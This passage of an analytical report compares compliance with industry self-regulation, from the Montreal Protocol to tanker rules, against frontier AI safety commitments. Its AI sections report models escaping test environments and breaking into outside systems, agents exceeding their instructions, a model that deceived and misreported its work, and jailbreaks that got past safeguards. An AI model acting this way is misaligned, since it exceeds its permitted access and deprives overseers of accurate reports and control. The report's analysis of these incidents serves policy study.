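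HCFCs, related gases that do less damage to ozone, filled part of the gap. Many refrigeration systems could switch to one of them, HCFC-22, fairly easily. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, but Congress limited these as well in 1990. Electronics companies moved to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for a new DuPont solvent. This undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. The transition went faster and earned DuPont less than the company had planned.

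The substitutes also influenced the treaty. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) accepts the common account, in which governments set a standard and companies invented ways to meet it, but argues that companies' decisions about technology also shaped the rules. If so, compliance was high partly because governments agreed to cuts that chemical companies could already see how to make. In June 1990, two years after DuPont's announcement, governments replaced the original target of a 50 percent cut by the end of the century with a complete phase-out by 2000.

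### The phase-out and the missing CFC-11

The treaty has halted 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The best-known lapse concerns CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam. All production should have ended by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that its atmospheric concentration had been falling more slowly since 2013, which suggested that somebody was making it again.

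Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. Some emissions continue legally because old foam and equipment leak. Science News reports that the 2019 level matched the average for 2008 to 2012, so emissions in 2018 were probably about 18,000 tonnes, or a third, above normal.

About half of the illegal CFC-11 emissions came from eastern China. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) studied the region's emissions using air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Journalists and campaigners found Chinese foam makers using the gas. According to idw, a German science news service, the Chinese authorities reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities, though their inspectors found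 far less CFC-11 than the atmospheric data implied. Eastern China also accounted for about 60 percent of the later fall in emissions.

The foam makers probably cheated because the substitute cost more. A more expensive substitute leaves some reason to cheat even decades into a successful regime. Those who cheated were not the large companies that had profited from the switch.

All governments have ratified the Montreal Protocol, and its paper duty falls mainly on them, so the paper rate is 100 percent. The working figure for the conduct duty is 99 percent, the share of production halted. The true figure may be somewhat lower because illegal producers do not report what they make, so we use a range of 95 to 99 percent.

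### The WHO code and the lack of anything else to sell

Formula makers had no substitute to sell, as CFC makers did with HFC-134a. The healthier alternative to formula is breast milk, which earns them nothing. The WHO code of 1981 limits how companies promote formula but still lets them sell it. They could compete on price or recipe instead, but neither reaches a new mother in hospital the way a free sample does.

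If every company stopped promoting formula at once, each might keep its market share and save on advertising. Total sales would probably still fall, because formula also competes with breastfeeding. A fully effective marketing code would therefore lose Nestlé some customers to breastfeeding, whereas the CFC ban moved many of DuPont's customers to a more expensive DuPont product.

Researchers have recorded violations ever since. *Global evidence of persistent violations of the International Code of Marketing* (Becker, Zambrano and colleagues, 2022) reviews 153 studies from at least 95 countries, dating from 1981 to August 2021, and concludes that marketing that violates the code continues. A national law does not seem to be enough to stop it. Bangladesh passed its own marketing act in 2013, but *Violations of International Code of Breast-milk Substitutes (BMS) in commercial settings* (Sheikh,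 Akter and colleagues, 2022), which looked for breaches in shops and media there, describes the code's implementation as inadequate. Violations also occur in richer countries. The title of a study of one Canadian region by Barry, Buckle and colleagues (2024) refers to "high rates" of violations.

A typical study samples the places where a mother might encounter the marketing. For *Assessing Compliance* (2024), Tello, Silva-Jaramillo and colleagues surveyed 330 mothers and 66 health professionals in Ecuador, visited 33 health facilities and 44 shops, and checked media and product labels. Such studies report violation rates as shares of mothers, shops or labels, which can't be converted into a share of companies. If five companies supply 100 shops and inspectors find forbidden promotions in 30 of them, the violation rate by shop is 30 percent. The compliance rate by company is 80 percent if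 one company was responsible for all the promotions and zero if each of the five was responsible for some.

Fewer countries take each successive step in enforcement, from passing a law to fining a company. *Are our babies off to a healthy start?* found that none of the 18 European countries it compared had fully implemented the code. Fifteen had provisions for fining violators, nine had a monitoring system and four passed violations on to the agencies concerned. Only Armenia and Turkey had fined a company in the previous three years. Governments can do more, at least for a while. In 2017 Cambodia ran a seven-month pilot in four urban areas with 85 monitors (Hou, Green and colleagues, 2019).

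On paper, 15 of 18 countries (83 percent) adopted the WHO code if a law with fines counts as adoption, and none did if only full implementation counts. The higher figure better matches a duty to adopt something, but it covers governments in one region and is weak evidence about companies.

The conduct rate has to be a judgement. If a company counts as compliant only when it follows the code everywhere it sells, few multinationals would pass, and the rate would be close to zero. Counting each shop or clinic separately would give companies credit for the places where they followed it. A working figure of 20 percent, with a range of 0 to 50 percent, seems reasonable, though it is even less certain than the rate for Responsible Care.

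### A safeguarded model as the substitute

One part of clause IV restricts deploying risky models, and developers have found a substitute for doing so. They sell a version of the model that blocks the dangerous uses and give the full capability to a few customers they have vetted.

Anthropic has gone furthest with this. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. In June it released a successor in two forms. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the general public and gave vetted users Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

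The two versions differ mostly in their classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a request to Fable concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $50 per million output tokens. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company kept the arrangement for its next models in September.

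OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had paused a month earlier over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, and rated its cyber capability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. Only approved security customers can buy it. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for public agencies and essential services (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*), so the restricted version may not earn much on its own.

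DNA synthesis screening is the closest match among the past regimes. A synthesis firm that screens orders turns away a few customers and sells the same product to everyone else. Fable's price and the small share of affected sessions suggest that a safeguarded model can be nearly as profitable as one without safeguards.

Some customers, however, lose more than the average suggests. Anthropic admits that its classifiers catch harmless requests, and for now it diverts most requests in biology and chemistry. A drug company would probably find far more than 5 percent of its sessions affected. The 5 percent figure is also early and comes from Anthropic itself.

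A model's safeguards can also be bypassed, whereas no customer can turn a replacement chemical such as HFC-134a back into a CFC. A skilled attacker may find a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and gain access to much of what the company promised to withhold. Anthropic reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. It also says that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief test, and that preventing them completely is probably impossible.

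### Risks that arise before release

CFCs did their damage once they escaped into the air, so DuPont could safely keep a tank of the gas. But a model can do harm while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it internally. Clause IV covers these cases too, since it applies to developing a model as well as deploying one.

This risk materialized in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from internal test environments and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites the security outlet CyberScoop. Selling customers a safeguarded version would not have prevented the incident, because it happened during testing.

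A developer worried about such risks could train a smaller model, cut the model off from the internet or use an older one for the work. Each option gives up some of the capability that justified the training, and none replaces the lost revenue. No substitute does much to reduce the cost of stopping work altogether.

Training a model to respect limits comes closest to a substitute. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07 percent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own tests, and the company could measure it only after training the model. A developer that has promised not to create a dangerous model needs to know whether the model will be dangerous before it has been trained.

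### How far open-weight models lag

A safeguarded version sells best as long as nobody offers the same capability without safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long that lasts by counting the days since a closed model on public sale first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind their internal systems could be longer.

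The research group Epoch AI gets similar results with a different index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyber capabilities, where companies are restricting access most, Epoch AI found a longer lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the cyber lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch tested different models on different tasks, so their figures do not show that the lag has grown since July. The lag may still grow, however. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models, as the United States tightens access to chips and closed developers get better at stopping others from copying their models'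 outputs.

AISI says that a lag of about half a year gives defenders some time to prepare. After that, attackers can download roughly the same capabilities that closed developers restricted. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, but they got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Some security researchers already complain that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, which gives customers like them a reason to leave a company that keeps its safety commitments.

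### Scores

Frontier AI's score at each date is the average of two scores, one for risks at release and one for risks before release, in training or internal use. In May 2024, developers already trained models to refuse harmful requests, but nobody knew whether this would still work for a model capable of severe harm. This partial alternative scores 3 for risks at release. Nothing comparable existed for risks before release, which score 1, so the average is 2. By late 2026, the score for release has risen to 4 because safeguarded versions are on sale at full price. Risks before release still score 1, so the average is 2.5, rounded up to 3. A reader who worries mainly about internal use would give a 2.

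The Montreal Protocol scores below 5 because most replacements were still years from sale in 1987. It scores above 3 because the leading producers expected to earn more from the replacements than from CFCs. Scores for regimes not discussed in this section are again provisional.

| Row | Score | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 4 | 3–4 | Replacements known but mostly not yet on sale; dearer for buyers, more profitable for leading makers |
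| Tanker equipment rules | 3 | 2–4 | Shipyards could build tankers with separate ballast tanks, at a higher price |
| Tanker discharge limits | 3 | 2–3 | Crews could keep oily water on board or unload it in ports that accepted it |
| Breast-milk substitutes code | 1 | 1–2 | No other marketing sold formula as well, and breastfeeding earns companies nothing |
| INPO | 4 | 3–5 | A plant that fixes its faults sells the same electricity, and often more of it |
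| Responsible Care | 3 | 2–4 | Cleaner processes existed for some chemicals and not for others |
| Chipmakers' PFC goal | 3 | 3–4 | Other gases and better processes could replace some uses |
| European carmakers' agreement | 3 | 2–4 | Diesel and smaller cars were on sale, but large cars usually earned more |
| DNA synthesis screening | 4 | 3–5 | Firms could turn away a few orders and sell the same product to everyone else |
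| Frontier AI, May 2024 | 2 | 1–3 | Refusal training for release; nothing for training or internal use |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | 3 | 2–4 | Safeguarded versions at full price; still little for training or internal use |

Among the four regimes with compliance rates so far, the two that score 4 for substitutes have conduct rates of 95 and 99 percent. Responsible Care scores 3 and has a rate of about 30 percent, and the WHO code scores 1 and has a rate of about 20 percent. This pattern fits the idea that substitutes help compliance, and the fit is closer than the one for concentration, but the two low rates are rough estimates. The tanker rows again have the same score, so substitutes do not explain the gap in their compliance either.

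## Cost of compliance

A substitute lowers the cost of keeping a promise but seldom removes it, so a company still has to decide whether the rest is worth paying. If it cares only about profit, it complies when

*C* < *p* × *L* + *R* + *G*

Here *C* is the cost of complying, after any savings. *p* is the chance that somebody detects a breach, and *L* is what the company then loses, so *p* × *L* is the expected penalty. *R* is the value of the reputation that compliance protects, and *G* is the cost of the regulation it helps to avoid. The Seoul commitments carry no fines, so *L* comes from things like lost customers, lawsuits and official investigations.

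*G* is usually smaller than it looks. Suppose an industry would pay $1 billion to avoid a new law, and one company's good behaviour makes the law 2 percentage points less likely. That behaviour is worth $20 million to the industry, but the company gets only part of that benefit, which is Olson's free-rider problem again.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion estimates a 20 percent chance that someone would expose a breach, which would cost it $1 billion, so the expected penalty is $200 million. The company also values its reputation for compliance at $150 million and its share of the avoided regulation at $100 million, so it will pay up to $450 million to keep its promise. Testing a new model costs only $50 million, so the company tests it.

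The results are bad, and the promise now requires the company to hold the model back for three months. A rival already sells a similar model and would take $600 million of the company's business in that time. That is more than the $450 million that breaking the promise would cost, so the company releases the model. If the rival had also held its model back, the loss might have been only $200 million, and the company would have waited.

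The $50 million expense stays the same whatever competitors do, but the harm from delay depends on their actions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A company that expected delay to do it little harm would have less reason to insist that others slow down too.

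The inequality does not account for conviction. Some executives and engineers would keep a safety promise at a loss because they believe in it, and frontier AI may have more of them than most industries. But conviction is hard to measure from outside, whereas company accounts contain some evidence of costs.

### The chipmakers' goal

Chip factories use PFCs to etch patterns into silicon and to clean the chambers where they deposit thin films. According to the EPA, these gases and their close relatives have on average 10,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide over a century and can stay in the atmosphere for 2,000 to 50,000 years. American chipmakers began working with the agency to cut emissions in 1996, three years before the World Semiconductor Council set its global goal of a 10 percent cut. Their trade association later agreed to the same target on behalf of 21 manufacturers.

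The baseline was emissions in 1995, but the council gave Korean and Taiwanese companies different baselines because, according to EPA, they had used negligible amounts of PFCs that year.

EPA's plan for the industry listed four ways to cut emissions: adjusting processes to need less gas (optimisation), switching to other gases, destroying leftover gas before it escaped (abatement), and capturing gas for reuse (recovery). The first two can save money. Older ways of cleaning a chamber let much of the gas pass through without reacting, so a process in which more of it reacted wasted and released less. Faster cleaning also gave the machine more time to make chips. EPA's *Semiconductor Industry* credits the partnership with identifying technologies that both reduced emissions and made production more efficient.

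Some cuts were more expensive. EPA reported significant advances in chemical vapour deposition, the film-making step, but said considerable work remained before companies could economically cut emissions from etching. The American trade association also spoke of "substantial investments". We have no total for the industry's spending, but the savings and the choice of methods suggest a net cost well below 1 percent of revenue.

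By 2010, the industry had cut its global emissions by 32 percent. Its goal was 10 percent, so its rate is capped at 100. American companies cut their emissions by 31 percent, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, and European companies cut theirs by 41 percent, according to the trade publication Electronic Specifier (2021).

Even so, the goal was not necessarily easy. EPA's presentation compared it with a projection labelled "16% Growth". If that means 16% a year, emissions would have risen about ninefold between 1995 and 2010 without any action. The projection may have been too high, but cutting total emissions while the industry grew quickly still required real changes.

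Some of the fall in emissions may reflect production moving elsewhere. An EPA paper on the shift of chipmaking towards China, Malaysia and Singapore describes the goal as covering most of the industry's emissions, which implies it did not cover all of them. The industry also supplied the emissions figures itself. A working figure of 100 percent, with a range of 90 to 100, allows for both problems.

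### The carmakers' target

The European carmakers' association, ACEA, had from 1998 to 2008 to cut carbon dioxide emissions from its members' new cars from 186 grams per kilometre, the 1995 level, to 140. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level by 2009. The three groups sold about 90 percent of new cars in the EU, according to DieselNet.

Progress was good at first. Average emissions in 2002 were 165 grams by the European Commission's figures and 163 by ACEA's, which already met the 2003 interim target of 165 to 170. But Just Auto's *CO2 emissions from new cars falling in Europe*, a trade news report from the time, carried ACEA's warning that further cuts would be far harder and could be costly.

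According to official figures, average emissions fell by 3 grams a year between 1995 and 2002, and carmakers then needed to cut about 4 grams a year to reach the target. They managed 1.3 grams a year over the next five years, leaving the average at 158.7 grams in 2007. Much of the early reduction had come from buyers switching to diesel, which could happen only once. Buyers also wanted bigger and more powerful cars, which usually earned carmakers more but offset some of the savings from better engines.

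The collective target made this worse, because a company that sold heavy cars could leave the cuts to others. Officials also didn't make the threat of a law seem urgent. A few years before the deadline, Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal* quoted an anonymous EU source who said carmakers would miss the target "by a little bit". The source's prediction of an average of 145 to 148 grams, which the source called "politically incorrect" to state, was also too optimistic.

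In 2008, average CO2 emissions from new cars in the EU fell by 5.2 grams per kilometre, to 153.5. The European Parliament's summary of the official results describes this as the largest relative drop since monitoring began. The economic crisis may have contributed, but the data showed no substantial shift to smaller cars. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (Transport & Environment, 2009) attributes that year's new fuel-saving models to record oil prices, new emissions-based car taxes, and the binding law then on its way. Higher fuel prices and the new taxes made efficient cars easier to sell, and the approaching law made delay more expensive, so carmakers had more reason to comply.

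Carmakers achieved 32.5 grams of the 46-gram cut they had promised, a compliance rate of 71 percent. The 2007 average, from before the late push, gives 59 percent. ACEA's members missed the target by 10 grams or more, according to Zemo Partnership's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008* (2009), so their rate was at most 78 percent. This report therefore uses 71 percent, with a range of 59 to 78. As with the chipmakers, the formal duty was to adopt the target, and every association did.

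By 2006 it was clear that the carmakers would fail, and the EU began preparing a law. Governments and the European Parliament agreed on it in December 2008. The law required an average of 130 grams per kilometre, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, so free riding no longer worked. The fine was €5 per car for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company 10 grams over would owe €710 on every car it sold.

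The carmakers' 1998 promise had nothing comparable in *L*. Its failure did lead to regulation, but only 14 years after they made the promise. Transport & Environment's *European Parliament and Member States Reach Agreement on Cars and CO2* (2008) called even the new law a postponement of the 2008 target. A company weighing the Seoul commitments could reasonably conclude that breaking a promise leads to regulation slowly, if at all.

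### Pricing the Seoul commitments

On this feature's five-point scale, a promise scores 5 if it costs under 0.1 percent of revenue, 3 if it costs about 1 percent, and 1 if it costs over 5 percent or makes the company lose its market lead. Developers publish little about their safety spending, so most of the costs below are rough estimates based on Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

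Writing a safety framework is cheap. For Anthropic, 0.1 percent of half a year's revenue was $16.3 million, enough to employ 65 people for those six months at $500,000 a year each, which is far more people than a framework needs. The duty would score 5, but it is not counted because it is a paper duty.

Testing a model takes specialists, computing power and outside evaluators. One percent of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year, or $163 million, would pay for 200 specialists at the same salary and leave $113 million for everything else. That budget is probably more than a thorough testing programme needs. A year earlier, it would have taken 14 percent of revenue. Rapid growth has made testing much easier to afford, though more capable models need more testing.

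Clause I also covers assessment during training, which can cost more. OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its most capable models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

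According to its accounts, Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If a company with the same costs had to monitor a tenth of its computing, at an overhead of 20 percent, monitoring would cost 1.1 percent of its revenue (20 percent of 10 percent of 55 percent). Monitoring all of it would cost 11 percent. The tenth is an assumption, and the overhead figure comes from a different company, but the estimate suggests a score of about 3 for testing and monitoring together.

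The cost of securing model weights is harder to estimate. Many of the controls, such as cutting research systems off from the internet and limiting who can reach them, protect against both thieves and a model trying to escape. OpenAI says that raising security in its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. A score of 3 is a guess, and the delays may matter more than the engineering cost.

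Delaying a release costs the developer the extra revenue the new model would have earned during the delay. If a model would raise revenue by 10 percent and comes out two months late, the developer loses 10 percent of two months' revenue, or 1.7 percent of a year's. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the delay would cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion. A company that can sell a safeguarded version in the meantime would lose less.

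The loss grows if customers leave. Based on figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose by about 147 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 45 percent from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals', but also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Losing a customer early is especially expensive because spending grows fast. According to The Indian Express, customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spend about $900 on average, even counting those who left.

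Stopping development altogether is the most expensive duty. A New York Times tally, cited by The Indian Express, puts Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres at up to $807 billion over the coming decade. That is about $80 billion a year, more than the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some agreements are conditional, and a company that stopped training could still use the capacity to run its existing models. But it would have paid for growth it could no longer pursue, while its rivals continued development.

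| Duty | Rough cost as a share of annual revenue | Score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a framework | Under 0.1 percent | 5 (paper duty, not counted) |
| Testing and monitoring models | About 1 percent, and more if monitoring is extensive | 3 |
| Securing model weights | Unknown, perhaps about 1 percent | 3 |
| Delaying a release by two months | 1 to 2 percent, and more if customers leave | 2 |
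| Stopping development | Over 5 percent, and probably the market lead | 1 |

### The pauses of 2026

Companies sometimes bear the larger costs. OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026 and cancelled a finished model. Anthropic also interrupted its work.

OpenAI's first pause came after its models broke into Hugging Face, the AI code repository, in July. The company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It later said that the run had restarted on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training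 runs and evaluations continued during the pause.

A second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

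The internet access seems a more likely trigger for the pause than OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Some coverage suggested that the disclosure was the cause, and Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) noted that the announcement of the pause came hours after it. But the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, about five days before the disclosure.

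On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed the limits of its tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there’s a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October the original model was due.

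Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, along with external cyber evaluations, according to its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, which probably prompted the pause. Its prospectus says the company also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, possibly during the same period.

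These decisions are evidence that developers will give up some time for safety, but weaker evidence that they would give up a lead. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled about 25 days, roughly a quarter of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed closed ones in December. The delay had evidently not left OpenAI far behind when GPT-6.2 came out. The company claimed that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

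The pauses may also have made commercial sense. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If another break-in would have lowered that by 1 percent, avoiding it was worth $12.5 billion to shareholders, far more than two months' delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size. A model that misreports its work is also a poor product. Since President Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", the companies probably feared American regulation less than another incident.

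All this fits the inequality. After the summer's incidents, a breach looked more likely to cause visible damage, so the companies were willing to give up more to prevent one. There is less reason to expect the same restraint from a developer that has had no incident, or one whose model is dangerous in ways customers would never notice.

### Scores

The four conduct duties in late 2026 score 3, 3, 2 and 1, and their average of 2.25 rounds to 2. Frontier AI also scores 2 for May 2024. Revenue was much smaller then, so any given safety budget took a larger share of it, but developers had less to monitor and weaker models to contain. Losing a lead would have been serious at either date.

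Apart from the chipmakers' and carmakers' rows, the scores for past regimes are provisional.

| Row | Score | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 4 | 3–5 | Large investments in replacements, which leading makers expected to sell at higher prices |
| Tanker equipment rules | 2 | 1–3 | Separate ballast tanks made ships dearer and took up space that could have held cargo |
| Tanker discharge limits | 3 | 2–4 | Extra work and time in port, partly offset by the oil saved |
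| Breast-milk substitutes code | 2 | 1–3 | Sales lost to breastfeeding, partly offset by lower spending on promotion |
| INPO | 4 | 3–5 | Repairs and training cost money, but a reliable plant earns more |
| Responsible Care | 3 | 2–4 | Codes set no amount, so members could largely choose what to spend |
| Chipmakers' PFC goal | 4 | 3–5 | Process changes that saved gas and machine time, with some costly equipment |
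| European carmakers' agreement | 2 | 1–3 | Cheap early gains, then costly technology or less profitable cars |
| DNA synthesis screening | 3 | 2–4 | Software, staff to review suspicious orders, and a few lost sales |
| Frontier AI, May 2024 | 2 | 1–3 | Small revenues, and a possible loss of the lead from holding a model back |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | 2 | 1–3 | Testing affordable, long delays and stopping very expensive |

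Six regimes have conduct rates. The three that score 4 for cost, where a higher score means a lower cost, have rates of 95 percent or more, while those that score 2 or 3 range from about 20 to 71 percent. Cost therefore separates good compliance from poor fairly well, but it does not explain which of the poorer performers complied better. Carmakers, for example, kept more of their promise than the members of Responsible Care did, although it was more expensive to keep.

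Compliance with the tanker rules is harder to explain with the inequality. Shipowners probably paid more for separate ballast tanks than for keeping within the discharge limits, yet Mitchell found that they complied with the equipment rules far more often. Something on the other side of the inequality must have outweighed the extra cost, and the most likely candidate is the chance of getting caught.

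## Observability

Observability is *p* in the inequality, the chance that somebody detects a breach. Even a large penalty won't deter a company that expects to go unnoticed. The chance of detection depends both on how hard people look and on what kind of evidence the promise makes available.

### Documents, equipment and behaviour

An outsider can check documents, equipment or behaviour. A document costs little to produce, and an outsider can quickly confirm that it exists. Equipment is more expensive, but the owner buys it once and it is still there when an inspector arrives. Behaviour is the hardest to check because it happens repeatedly, often out of sight, and the evidence of it fades over time. Compliance should therefore be highest for duties to publish documents, lower for duties to install equipment, and lowest for duties to act in a certain way every time.

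Repetition alone explains some of this. If a crew obeys a rule on 95 percent of its voyages and makes ten voyages a year, it has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of going a year without a breach. An owner who has to fit equipment decides whether to comply only once per ship.

The easiest things to check usually reveal the least about harm. It is easy to confirm that a company has published a safety framework, but this reveals little about whether the company is preventing harm. Checking for equipment reveals more when the equipment makes the harmful behaviour difficult or pointless.

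An industry scores 5 if outsiders check its conduct directly and routinely, 3 if they check only equipment or documents, and 1 if they must rely on companies' own statements. When the commitment is to install equipment, inspecting the equipment counts as checking conduct directly and can earn a 5.

### The limits on what captains could discharge

The oil rules of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, are the best natural test of this reasoning because the same tanker owners faced both kinds of rule. About 0.4 percent of a tanker's cargo clings to its tanks after delivery. On an average ship that is 400 tons of oil per voyage, according to Mitchell's case study. Tankers used to discharge a million tons or more of this residue a year, about twice as much oil as accidents spilled.

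MARPOL sets three limits on these discharges:

- Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, a captain may discharge only "clean ballast", which leaves no visible trace of oil on the water.
- Elsewhere, the limit is 60 litres of oil per mile.
- Over a whole ballast voyage, the limit is 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity.

The limit for the whole voyage is the strictest. If 400 tons is 0.4 percent of the cargo, the ship carries 100,000 tons and may discharge 6.7 tons. A captain who dumped all 400 tons would discharge 60 times the limit. The limit per mile alone would not have prevented this, because 400 tons of crude oil is roughly 470,000 litres, which a ship could spread over about 7,800 miles without exceeding that limit.

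Patrol aircraft and ships looked for breaches of the first two limits. A country that caught a tanker leaving a visible slick near its coast could prosecute in its own courts. Only the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, could prosecute breaches of the 60-litre limit. Many owners register their ships under a flag of convenience, in a country with which they have little real connection. Dempsey (1984), in *Compliance and Enforcement in International Law*, argued that this practice had significantly undermined the previous treaty on oil discharges. The 60-litre limit was also hard to check, because a pilot can see a slick but can hardly tell whether a ship is releasing 50 litres a mile or 70.

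Inspectors had a cleverer way to check the limit for the whole voyage. If a tanker arrived to load oil with clean tanks, they could safely assume it had dumped the residue at sea. But the inspectors worked for oil-exporting countries, which probably had little to gain from enforcement because the polluted beaches were often elsewhere and delaying a tanker meant delaying a sale.

Investigators can sometimes prove that a document is false more easily than they can prove that a ship discharged oil. In 1998 the cruise line Royal Caribbean pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included false statements and obstruction, and paid a $9 million fine. According to the trade publication Marine Link, this was the first American prosecution of a foreign-flag ship over inaccurate entries in its oil record book. Four years earlier, Liberia, the flag state of one of the company's ships, had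 accepted the company's denial of dumping. Tankers must also carry monitors that record their discharges, according to the *North Sea Manual on Maritime Pollution Offences* from OSPAR, the commission that protects the North-East Atlantic.

Counts of known breaches do not give a compliance rate. *Marine Pollution* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found almost 2,400 confirmed cases of foreign-flag ships illegally discharging oil, garbage or other harmful substances into American coastal waters between 1993 and 1998. That is about 400 a year, but it covers all kinds of commercial ship and leaves out undetected discharges. More patrols would have raised the count even if crews had discharged no more.

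### The equipment owners had to install

MARPOL also required two technologies. Segregated ballast tanks never hold cargo, so the water in them stays free of oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil from the cargo instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built between 1980 and 1982 needed segregated tanks, and those built later needed both.

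Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship. Ignoring interest, that is $25,000 a voyage over 200 voyages, plus the $1,500 that Mitchell gives for extra running costs. Careful handling of the residue could instead save $17,000 a voyage in oil. Most shipping states therefore opposed the equipment rules, and accepted them largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

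Crude oil washing was easier for owners to accept. Barker and Allsop, in *Crude Oil Washing Implementation and Operating Procedures*, an account from BP's shipping company, explain that the method preserved cargo capacity on existing tankers and stopped sludge from building up in their tanks.

Inspectors could check for the equipment during construction and at any port. In port, they normally only had to ask for a valid certificate. They could examine the ship more closely if it had none or if they had clear grounds to think that the certificate did not match the ship.

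| Rule | Who could detect a breach | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ballast near coasts | Patrol aircraft and ships | Prosecution by the country that detected it |
| 60 litres per mile | Patrol aircraft and ships | Prosecution by the flag state |
| 1/15,000 of capacity per voyage | Inspectors in oil-exporting countries | Prosecution by that country or the flag state |
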